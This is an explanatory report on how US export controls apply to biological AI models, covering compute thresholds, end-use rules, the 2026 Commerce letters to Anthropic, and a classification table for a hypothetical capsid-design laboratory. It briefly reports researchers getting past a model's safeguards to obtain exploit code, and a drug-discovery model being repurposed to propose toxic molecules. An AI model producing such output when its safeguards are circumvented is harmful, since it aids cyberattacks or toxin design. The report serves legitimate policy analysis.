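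| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid model | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.06% |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 1% |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | About 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 2% |
| Hypothetical general model | 70 billion | 238 trillion | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100% |

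EvolutionaryScale's researchers reported the size and total operations of their protein model ESM3 in a 2024 paper, along with a count of 771 billion unique tokens. Putting that count into the formula gives only 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than half the reported total. The reported total implies about 1.8 trillion tokens, so the model probably saw many tokens more than once. Repeated passes count as training, so a laboratory that makes them but enters only the size of its dataset will get too low a figure.

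For Evo 2, the Arc Institute and its collaborators reported 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens in 2025, which the formula converts to about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out some of the work of processing very long DNA sequences. Even so, a biological model released in 2026 would have needed about 45 times Evo 2's computation to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

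The formula does not suit every model. In some designs, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, and the developer should count only those. Models that predict three-dimensional structures often repeat calculations over pairs of amino acids, so their computation rises faster than the number of tokens. The formula's estimate would have been enough for a model the size of the capsid designer, but a developer close to the threshold would have needed its actual training records.

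### The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold for biological models

Discussions of biological AI sometimes cite 10<sup>23</sup> operations alongside 10<sup>26</sup>. The lower figure came from Executive Order 14110 and was never an export control threshold. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a week after 4E091 took effect.

The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on matters such as planned training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Until the department defined its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if they were trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order did not give these models an ECCN or require a licence to send their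 weights abroad.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference for biological models. ESM3 exceeded the order's biological threshold by a factor of about 11, and Evo 2, released after the revocation, by a factor of about 22, but neither came near 10<sup>26</sup>. The capsid model used 60% of the computation in the biological threshold and would have reached it with about 1.7 trillion training tokens instead of 1 trillion.

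BIS set the threshold in 4E091 at 10<sup>26</sup> for all models, with no lower figure for biology. Listing 10<sup>23</sup> under 4E091 in a mapping table is a mistake, because that figure comes from a separate reporting requirement that no longer exists.

### Compute as a proxy for biological risk

An exporter can calculate training compute from its own records, and the figure, unlike uplift, does not depend on who uses the model. Developers of large models usually set a compute budget before training starts, so a company could have anticipated a licence requirement before it had a model to test.

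Bureau of Industry and Security officials relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its parameter count, dataset size and training compute. For a general language model, better overall performance may well include better answers to biological questions. A high compute threshold also affects few developers, since training at that scale takes thousands of advanced chips for several months.

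But BIS claimed only that compute and performance rise together "given a fixed model architecture", which gives no basis for comparing a chatbot with a protein model. A specialised model can do one biological task well with a tiny fraction of a chatbot's training compute, because it does not also have to learn French or programming. The capsid model's training compute would have been 1,700 times below the threshold even if its designs were better than anything a frontier chatbot could produce.

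Compute also doesn't measure what the training data contains. If the Boston laboratory had trained the same model on the same number of tokens from a listed virus instead of AAV, the count would still be 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Evo 2's count likewise doesn't reflect that its developers left out human viruses. Adding them back by training the largest version of Evo 2 on even a billion bases of viral sequence would take only about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> more operations, roughly one ten-thousandth of its original training compute.

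A large general model could also have matched 4E091 for reasons unrelated to biology. Subject to the exclusions in the entry's notes, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on computer code and mathematics would have matched even if its developer had removed every biology text from the data. BIS would not have considered this a mistake, because it was also worried about cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance, and it designed the entry for frontier models in general. This breadth is a problem only when somebody uses 4E091 to measure biological risk.

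The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. BIS observed that private advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing resources. A fixed threshold would gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered. It would also leave out gains made after training, such as from agentic scaffolding. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

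Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>22</sup> operations for every model would have covered the capsid model, but also a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The executive order avoided some of this by applying its lower threshold only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it would still have covered a large model of crop genomes and missed a small model of a dangerous virus. Compute is a reasonable first filter for general-purpose models, but the organisms in the training data and the model's task are better guides to which specialised biological models deserve attention.

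### How BIS withdrew the entry

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* dates the announcement to 13 May, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) to 12 May. According to Wiley Rein, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice later.

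4E091 stayed in the regulations for the 18 months before the formal notice. The enforcement pause did not suspend older controls. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes guidance from 31 May 2026 in which BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences to send advanced computing items to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, wherever they operated. In July 2026, a letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) still had "rescission" in quotation marks.

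The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed the withdrawal with its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, which also restricts how much computing power data centres may provide to Chinese companies. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the changes formalised the rescission announced in 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the deletions that matter for model weights: ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l), and the AIA licence exception for allies. The rule is interim, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline, but the removal is already in effect.

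The date of a transfer therefore determines what its record should show.

| Date of transfer | Status of 4E091 |
|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | On the list; compliance not yet due |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | On the list; BIS not enforcing it |
| From 19 November 2026 | Not on the list |

A copy of the regulations from the summer of 2026 shows 4E091 with its worldwide licence requirement and no indication that BIS had stopped enforcing it, because the agency announced that decision without changing the text. Somebody using that copy now might apply for a licence under an entry that has been removed, or try to rely on exception AIA, which has also been removed. Conversely, readers of 2025 headlines that BIS "rescinds" the rule may think 4E091 left the list in May of that year, when BIS had only stopped enforcing it. The laboratory should check the date of any copy it uses,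 and of the text behind any classification tool.

For the capsid model, the laboratory can record that its weights were far below the threshold while 4E091 existed, and that the entry no longer exists after 18 November 2026. No other entry examined so far covers the weights, so they would be EAR99 unless the laboratory finds another match. They could still need a licence because of the Chinese institute's identity or its plans for the model. BIS can also impose requirements on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, so an AI developer cannot rely on the list alone.

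## When no entry fits: end uses, recipients and letters to companies

The capsid model's weights match no entry on the Commerce Control List, so the laboratory can treat them as EAR99. It still has to check who will receive them and what they will be used for, because some rules apply to EAR99 items too. The table lists the five rules that matter most for a biological AI tool.

| Rule | Trigger | What the person must know | What it does not cover |
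|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.4 | An item's use in chemical or biological weapons, in any country | That somebody will use the item this way | Items outside the EAR; dangerous research that is not for a weapon |
| Section 744.6 | "Support" by a U.S. person for those weapons, or for military intelligence in certain countries | For a service, that it may assist or benefit them | People who are not U.S. persons |
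| Section 744.22 | An item's use by or for military intelligence in certain countries | That the item is at least partly for this purpose | Most other military recipients |
| Entity List | A listed party's role in the transaction | Nothing; the listing is enough | Unlisted parties, with some doubt about subsidiaries |
| General Prohibition 10 | Dealing with an item connected to an EAR violation | That a violation has happened or is about to | Items with no such violation |

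The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes that knowledge under the EAR includes "reason to know". Awareness that something is highly probable is enough, and BIS can infer that awareness if an exporter deliberately avoided the facts. A laboratory therefore cannot protect itself by not asking its partner what the model is for.

### Biological weapons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that somebody will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. No licence exception is available. BIS reviews each application individually, considering factors such as the recipient's assurances and the importing country's nonproliferation record. It refuses the licence if the export would contribute materially to a weapon.

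Section 744.4 does not automatically apply when a safety test shows that the capsid model can design shells that avoid human antibodies. The test doesn't show what a recipient will do with the model, and gene therapists want that ability too. But the result does give the laboratory more reason to be suspicious if a customer asks for that function and refuses to explain why.

Section 744.4 also leaves out a use that biosecurity assessors consider very dangerous. A civilian institute might plan to make an influenza virus spread more easily in order to study it. A risk taxonomy would flag the project because an accident could be catastrophic, but section 744.4 would apply only if the exporter had reason to know of a weapons purpose.

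Section 744.6 restricts the activities of U.S. persons, whichever items they handle. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR) defines support to include any contract, service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" a biological weapon. This is a lower standard than section 744.4's, which requires the exporter to know that somebody will use the item for a weapon. Support also includes moving foreign items between foreign countries for a weapons programme. No licence exceptions apply to the weapons prohibitions.

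Under section 744.6, an American biologist who runs a freely downloadable protein model for a weapons programme needs a licence, even though the model is outside the EAR. BIS would refuse the licence if the work made a material contribution to the programme. The section's exclusion for published information and fundamental research applies only to its provisions on advanced chips. A BIS licence would not make the biologist's work legal under criminal law.

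The definition of a U.S. person includes anyone physically in the United States. The Boston laboratory's Chinese employee is therefore a U.S. person under section 744.6 but a foreign person under the deemed export rule.

### Military intelligence, listed parties and past violations

*§ 744.22* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) regulations restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers involving the military-intelligence end uses and end users of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and several embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. A military-intelligence end use means making, operating or maintaining certain military items that support such an organisation. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption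 of denial.

These definitions leave out most of a country's armed forces. A Chinese army hospital that studies gene therapy is not normally an intelligence organisation. Section 744.21 has a broader rule on military end users, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says that for China it covers only the items in a supplement to the regulations. That supplement identifies items by ECCN, so it does not include an EAR99 protein model. The hospital could receive the model without a licence unless the hospital was on the Entity List or another end-use rule applied.

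The Entity List names foreign organisations and individuals, and states which items need a licence if one of them takes part in a transaction. For many of these parties, a licence is needed for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. An exporter who forgets to check the list can commit a violation without knowing anything about the customer. This can happen with research equipment, as when Plexon sold brain-recording systems to a listed Chinese academy.

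In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by listed parties, but it then suspended that rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension could be extended, so an exporter has to check the rule's current status before clearing a company with a listed owner.

General Prohibition 10 applies when someone knows that a violation of the export rules involving an item has occurred or is about to occur. Suppose the German hospital sends a listed bioreactor to China without a required licence, and somebody there asks the Boston laboratory to repair it. If the laboratory knows about the illegal shipment, it may not service the machine. The prohibition also covers buying, storing, using, selling and financing such an item.

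BIS applied the same prohibition to AI hardware in May 2025. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the agency warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, because the chips' makers probably lacked licences for the U.S. technology they relied on. A laboratory whose partner trains biological models on Ascend chips should find out whether the necessary authorisations exist before joining the work.

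### Training a model for somebody else

In the same month, BIS issued a policy statement on companies that supply chips or services to train AI models for parties with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Mondaq summary describes three acts that could violate the EAR if the person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

- exporting advanced chips for the training, including to a data-centre company
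- transferring chips that a data-centre company already holds
- providing support services as a U.S. person

Training a model for a Chinese customer is not a violation in itself, but the law firm regards it as a red flag that obliges an exporter to ask further questions. BIS also warned foreign companies that it could put them on the Entity List for training models that might support these end uses.

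The statement defines training broadly, as feeding a model large amounts of data and using optimisation to improve its output. If the Boston laboratory offers to fine-tune its capsid model on the Chinese institute's data, it should ask separately what that work is for, even if it has already cleared the original weights. The person doing the fine-tuning provides a service, which section 744.6 can cover even if no file leaves Boston.

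### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Under several of these sections, including 744.4 and 744.22, BIS may notify a company that specified transactions need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable, even if the company has not found a risk itself. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter. If a shipment is already on its way, the company must stop it until BIS grants a licence. The public may learn of a letter only from the company that received it. An April 2025 letter on Nvidia's H20 chips, for example, became public through Nvidia's securities filing and led to a $5.5 billion charge, according to National Law Review.

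On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one language model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, or face civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

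According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) in the letter, which gives the power to require licences because of a military-intelligence risk. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He did not rely on an ECCN, although 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time.

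The order took effect immediately. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

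Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but BIS also gave availability elsewhere as one reason for leaving smaller models out of 4E091.

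Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained controlled, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, but only for users the government had approved.

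He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved users. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

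In this case, Commerce imposed a worldwide licence requirement because of what a model could do, without matching the model to an ECCN, and a developer could not have found that requirement on the list. Even if a mapping table correctly shows "no ECCN" for a biological capability, Commerce could still send a letter of this kind. The case does not show, however, that the government considers any model's biological abilities a reason for control.

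A letter about biological weapons would more naturally cite section 744.4(b), which applies anywhere in the world. But that paragraph refers to a specific export, or to sending specified items "to a certain end-user", so its wording suits a letter about one suspicious customer better than one about every foreigner.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's customers sent prompts to a server and got answers back without receiving a copy of either model, so the letter raised the question of whether that exchange is an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

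Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model separately. The weights are the easiest to control as technology, but ordinary users never see them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. Outputs could also be technology if they contain information necessary for a controlled item. He finds it far from clear that remote use alone is an export.

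Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a more detailed case against Commerce. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

Commerce could answer that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make every chatbot answer a release of the model.

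This argument is strong for access in general, but it does not cover every answer. If a hosted model gives a user in China an unpublished method for producing Nipah virus, the user has received an answer that could be 1E001 technology. Biology fits this theory better than cybersecurity did in the Anthropic case, because the list names the viruses and toxins, whereas Lutnick identified no controlled item that the models' outputs would help make. Even so, the theory would justify controlling only particular answers, and a ban on all foreign use would need a further reason, such as evidence that the developer's filters do not work.

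It is also unclear who would be responsible for such an answer. Bloomfield and colleagues think it could be the model's developer or the company that deploys it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes developers who would rather make users responsible, because the technology stays on domestic servers.

Section 744.6 covers services, so a U.S. company that knowingly runs a hosted protein model for a biological weapons project needs a licence whether or not access to the model is an export. BIS can also notify U.S. persons under section 744.6 that an activity needs a licence because it could involve this kind of support. From its text, the section appears to be a firmer basis for restricting a hosted biological model than treating every prompt as an export, though BIS would still have to connect the activity to weapons.

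Other objections to the Anthropic letter concern its reach and the way Commerce issued it. Section 744.22 names particular countries, but the letter's licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

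In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act, and whether models that remained available had the same capability. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce exceeded its authority. The withdrawal a week later removed the immediate burden but left the legal question unresolved.

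### How BIS's view of remote computing changed

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR, reasoning that a company renting out computing power does not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. Cloud companies relied on these opinions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not restrict access through an application or programming interface, but BIS warned in its policy statement of May 2025 that a provider's services could still be unlawful if the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

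In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. BIS had supported the bill, but it did not become law. Critics of the Anthropic letter take this as evidence that BIS did not already have the power. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

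The November 2026 rule went further by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a threshold to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each.

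A data centre can need a licence even if it did not import the chips, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. If a foreign data centre refuses to give an exporter enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate new content, such as protein design tools.

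The new requirement applies to chips and servers, so it does not determine whether a prompt to a hosted model is an export. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has authorized BIS to impose every part of the rule. If the Boston laboratory runs its capsid model on a server in Massachusetts, the rule appears not to cover it, even if Chinese researchers use the model. If the laboratory rents a large data centre abroad, the data centre's operator may need to ask who the model's users are.

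### Foreign experts in biosecurity tests

Deemed-export rules can also make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers need foreign biosecurity experts for their evaluations, which can contain controlled information. A licence to share that information with them can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish an evaluation in weeks. If the licence would take too long, developers can delay the release, leave foreign experts out of the tests, or risk a violation. Fixing a flaw may involve sharing the same information again.

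Under the EAR, the problem is narrower for experts from allied countries than this suggests, because most biological technology no longer needs a licence for Australia Group members. A British tester can normally see an unpublished method for producing Nipah virus without a licence. But ricin technology needs a licence even for Canada, so the restriction still covers one of the article's examples, a Canadian who writes prompts about making ricin. Testers from countries outside the group, such as Singapore or Brazil, face the wider restriction. Information about military agents, which falls under the ITAR, is even harder to share.

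Bloomfield and colleagues find two other routes in the EAR. Licence exception GOV can cover a foreign government agency that works with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, if the information is for official use. This might help a public institute but not its private contractors. BIS can also issue a multi-year licence for repeated transfers to named people, so a developer with a stable team could apply before it has a model to test.

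They want BIS and the State Department to go further and create a safe harbour, an exception for approved organisations that carry out genuine biosecurity tests. The exception could be limited to experts from low-risk countries, and organisations would have to screen staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records and accept audits. They also ask for faster licence reviews and for guidance confirming that such tests do not count as support for weapons under section 744.6.

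The paper concedes that export controls also give developers a reason to test their models before release. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be liable. The safe harbour need not weaken this incentive, since it would protect the test and not the public release. But the incentive depends on BIS treating the model's answers as exports and the developer as the exporter, which is unsettled.

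Official policy has moved in related areas, but in August 2026 section 744.6 still had no exclusion for good-faith testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models, which is a different matter from letting private evaluators share information with foreign colleagues. In the second Anthropic letter, Commerce freed a company's whole foreign workforce from a licence requirement at once. However, Commerce had created that requirement by letter, whereas the requirement for 1E001 technology comes from the published list.

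### Getting an official answer

A laboratory that cannot resolve a question itself can write to BIS, but it has to choose the right procedure.

| Procedure | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification request | Which ECCN covers the item, or that it is EAR99 | Whether the item is subject to the EAR; whether the recipient or use creates a licence requirement |
| Advisory opinion | How BIS interprets a rule on the facts given | Different facts; whether BIS will change its interpretation |
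| Licence application | Whether BIS permits a particular transaction, and on what conditions | Other items, recipients and uses |

The Boston laboratory could submit a classification request that describes the file format, the training data and the organisms involved. BIS might then say whether it treats the weights as software or technology. An EAR99 classification would not clear the Chinese institute as a recipient, because BIS would have assessed only the file.

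An advisory opinion suits a question such as whether Chinese researchers may use the model through a website. The laboratory should describe who the users are and what they can see and download. Companies relied on the cloud advisory opinions for more than a decade, but those opinions did not stop Commerce from taking a different view of Anthropic's models.

If the laboratory already knows that a transaction needs a licence, such as showing 1E001 technology for a listed virus to its Chinese employee, it should apply for one. If no licence is necessary, BIS normally returns the application without action. The EAR set time limits of 14 days for a classification, 30 for an advisory opinion and 90 for resolving a licence application or referring it to the President. Exporters' reports of delays suggest that a laboratory should not plan a project around those limits.

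### The laboratory's three recipients

The German hospital is the simplest case. The laboratory checks its name, and those of any intermediaries, against the Entity List and the other restricted-party lists. It also asks what the hospital will use the model for and whether it will pass the weights on. If the answers fit ordinary gene-therapy research and no restricted party is involved, the laboratory can send the hospital the weights without a licence. A later transfer from Germany to another country would need a separate check.

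Suppose the Chinese institute is not on the Entity List, but a listed company owns 60% of it. If the affiliates rule is in force, the institute is subject to its owner's restrictions, and the laboratory may need a licence even for EAR99 weights. If BIS has extended the suspension, ownership alone does not create that requirement. The laboratory should still find out whether the owner will receive or use the model, because that would make the owner a party to the transaction.

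The laboratory must also ask about the institute's military work. A joint project with an army hospital would not by itself trigger section 744.22, but a project for an intelligence unit could. If the institute wants capsids for delivering a toxin and gives no medical reason, the laboratory should stop and seek advice under section 744.4, whoever owns the institute. The laboratory should keep the institute's written answers with the test results it had when it asked the questions.

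The Chinese employee can run the model and open the EAR99 weights in Boston, as long as the laboratory has no reason to suspect a prohibited use. The safety evaluation report may still need a deemed-export licence. If BIS sent the laboratory a letter like Anthropic's first one, the employee would lose access to the weights too, and probably to the hosted model. The laboratory should therefore know which accounts belong to foreign nationals and be able to suspend them individually, so that it would not have to shut off the model for everyone.

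## Building a mapping table and testing it

The laboratory has now worked through every step for one tool. If it keeps the results in a table, it can reuse most of the reasoning for the next tool. The table below starts from the eight categories of the Global Risk Index. A category such as "Protein engineering" has no ECCN of its own, so each row is an item that somebody might send or show to a foreign recipient.

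The rows assume that the item is unpublished unless marked otherwise, that the EAR, not the ITAR, apply, and that the transfer takes place on or after 19 November 2026. Confidence is high where the entry's wording settles the question, moderate where someone has to apply a term such as "required", and low where the EAR leave the question open and the laboratory should ask BIS.

| Index category | Item transferred | Candidate ECCNs | Deciding fact | Likely result | Confidence |
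|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Weights trained further on AAV data only | 1E001 | Is any portion peculiar to a listed virus? | No match | Moderate |
| Viral vector design | Plasmid with the surface-protein gene of vesicular stomatitis virus | 1C353 | Is the gene specific to a listed virus? | 1C353 | High |
| Protein engineering | Weights of a general protein model | 1E001, 2E001 | Is any portion peculiar to a listed agent or machine? | No match | Moderate |
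| Protein engineering | File with a new conotoxin sequence | 1E001 | Does the sequence code for a working conotoxin? | 1E001 if it does | Low |
| Protein engineering | Enzyme design that lets a synthesizer exceed 1,500 bases | 2E001 | Does the enzyme bring the machine within 2B352.j? | 2E001 | Moderate |
| Small biomolecule design | Method for producing neosaxitoxin | 1E001 | Is the method peculiar to that toxin? | 1E001 | Moderate |
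| Small biomolecule design | Weights of a general drug-screening model | 1E001, chemical entries | Is any portion peculiar to a listed toxin or chemical? | No match | Moderate |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Published weights of a genome model | None | Can anyone download them and pass them on? | Outside the EAR | High |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Harmless strain given a virulence gene from the plague bacterium | 1C353 | Does the gene meet one of the two tests of harmfulness? | 1C353 | Moderate |
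| Genetic modification and genome design | Program that plans and makes genes on a listed synthesizer | 2D352 | Is it designed for that machine, and can it both design and build? | 2D352 | Moderate |
| Pathogen property prediction | Weights trained further on unpublished chikungunya virus data | 1E001 | Are the weights technology for developing the virus? | Possibly 1E001 | Low |
| Pathogen property prediction | Weights trained further on a common-cold coronavirus | 1E001 | Is the virus listed? | No match | High |
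| Immune system modeling and vaccine design | Method for growing chikungunya virus to make a vaccine | 1E001 | Is the method peculiar to growing that virus? | 1E001 | Moderate |
| Immune system modeling and vaccine design | Cell measurements from a listed cytometer | 3E069 | Does the file contain information for making the instrument? | No match | High |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Prediction that a gene from a listed bacterium widens its host range | 1E001 | Is the prediction necessary for developing the organism or gene? | Possibly 1E001 | Low |
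| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Procedures for installing, running and servicing a listed bioreactor | 2E301 | Do they amount to "use" technology for that bioreactor? | 2E301 | Moderate |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | AI agent sold as a package with a listed synthesizer | 2D352 | Is the package designed for that machine? | Possibly 2D352 | Low |

A single category can lead to different ECCNs, so a table with one ECCN per category would be wrong for many items. Protein engineering leads to 1E001, 2E001 or no match, depending on whether the protein is a toxin, a component of a DNA synthesizer or something else. 1E001 is a likely or possible result in five of the eight categories because it covers technology for any listed pathogen or toxin, whatever kind of tool produced it.

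The two rows on pathogen property prediction differ only in the virus, but only the chikungunya model raises a question under the list.

Small-molecule tools also need checking against chemical entries, such as 1C350 on weapons precursors. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours by reversing its objective, so that it proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. A classifier would still have to compare each molecule with the listed chemicals and toxins.

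Automation tools vary as much. Chan and colleagues also describe BioMARS, in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot that grows cells. Software for such a robot would not match 2D352, because the robot does not make DNA.

Manlangit and colleagues concluded that no U.S. or British instrument creates an enforceable trigger for an AI-generated protein design before somebody makes physical material. The conotoxin row suggests an exception, since an unpublished sequence for a listed toxin could need a licence while it is still a text file. Their conclusion holds for most proteins, because most are not on any list.

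The laboratory should also record in each row the date of the regulations it used, the exact agent or machine, the name of the person who decided, and the checks still to be done. "No match" means only that the item is probably EAR99, so the laboratory still has to check the end use and the recipient. According to Zakaria, the index's 57 frontier tools come from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The laboratory therefore has to confirm that a foreign tool is subject to the EAR before using the table, and it will often have to add rows.

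### The capsid model and its three recipients

The table below combines the results for the Boston laboratory. It assumes that the recipient checks raise no concern and that the licence would be for chemical and biological (CB) reasons.

| Part | Classification | Hospital in Germany | Institute in China | Chinese employee in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code, AAV data and capsid sequences | EAR99 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
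| DNA for the capsid gene | EAR99; other genes need their own check | No licence | No licence | Deemed export rule does not cover materials |
| Steps for growing AAV | EAR99 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Procedures for the 50-litre bioreactor | Possibly 2E301 | No licence | Licence if 2E301 | Licence if 2E301 |
| Safety evaluation report | Possibly 1E001 | No licence, unless it covers ricin or saxitoxin technology | Licence if 1E001 | Licence if 1E001 |
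| The bioreactor itself | 2B352 | No licence | Licence | Deemed export rule does not cover equipment |

The laboratory can send the German hospital the model and everything needed to run it. Only the evaluation report could need a CB licence for Germany, and then only if it contains unpublished technology for ricin or saxitoxin.

The employee can keep working with the model. The laboratory should store the evaluation report and the bioreactor procedures where the employee cannot open them until it has classified them or obtained a licence.

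### How BioExport Navigator makes the translation

*BioExport Navigator* (Durrani, 2026) attempts the same translation for transfers from the United States to China. Durrani built the tool at the AIxBio Hackathon on 24–26 April 2026, which Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon* announced as a weekend for building biosecurity tools. She presents it as a weekend prototype, and it can fairly be judged as one, but its mistakes are still worth examining because a more polished table could easily contain them.

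The tool is a decision tree with five stages:

1. The user selects an origin and a destination.
2. The tool checks the recipient against the government's Consolidated Screening List. A restricted recipient produces a red alert that overrides any ECCN.
3. The tool determines whether the transfer is a physical export, a digital transfer or a deemed export.
4. The user selects a capability from the Global Risk Index.
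5. The tool displays a status card. Green means that no licence is required, and yellow that an exception may apply. Red means a presumption of denial because of the recipient, the capability or the destination. A separate warning covers support by U.S. persons.

Several of these choices are sound. The tool checks the recipient even if no ECCN applies, and it treats technical help as something that may need a licence. Durrani also recognised that a small specialised model can be dangerous even if it falls below the compute threshold in 4E091.

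The main weakness is the fourth stage. Durrani deliberately used functional triggers "rather than focusing on specific pathogens", so the decision logic she describes does not account for which organism the model concerns. It also omits whether the file is public and which part of the tool the user wants to send. Those facts determine most of the rows in the mapping table.

The red card for a destination is also too broad. Sending an EAR99 item to China does not require a licence merely because China is in Country Group D:5. Licence applications for listed recipients do not always face a presumption of denial, because the Entity List sets the licence requirement and review policy for each party.

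### Redoing its example and three tests

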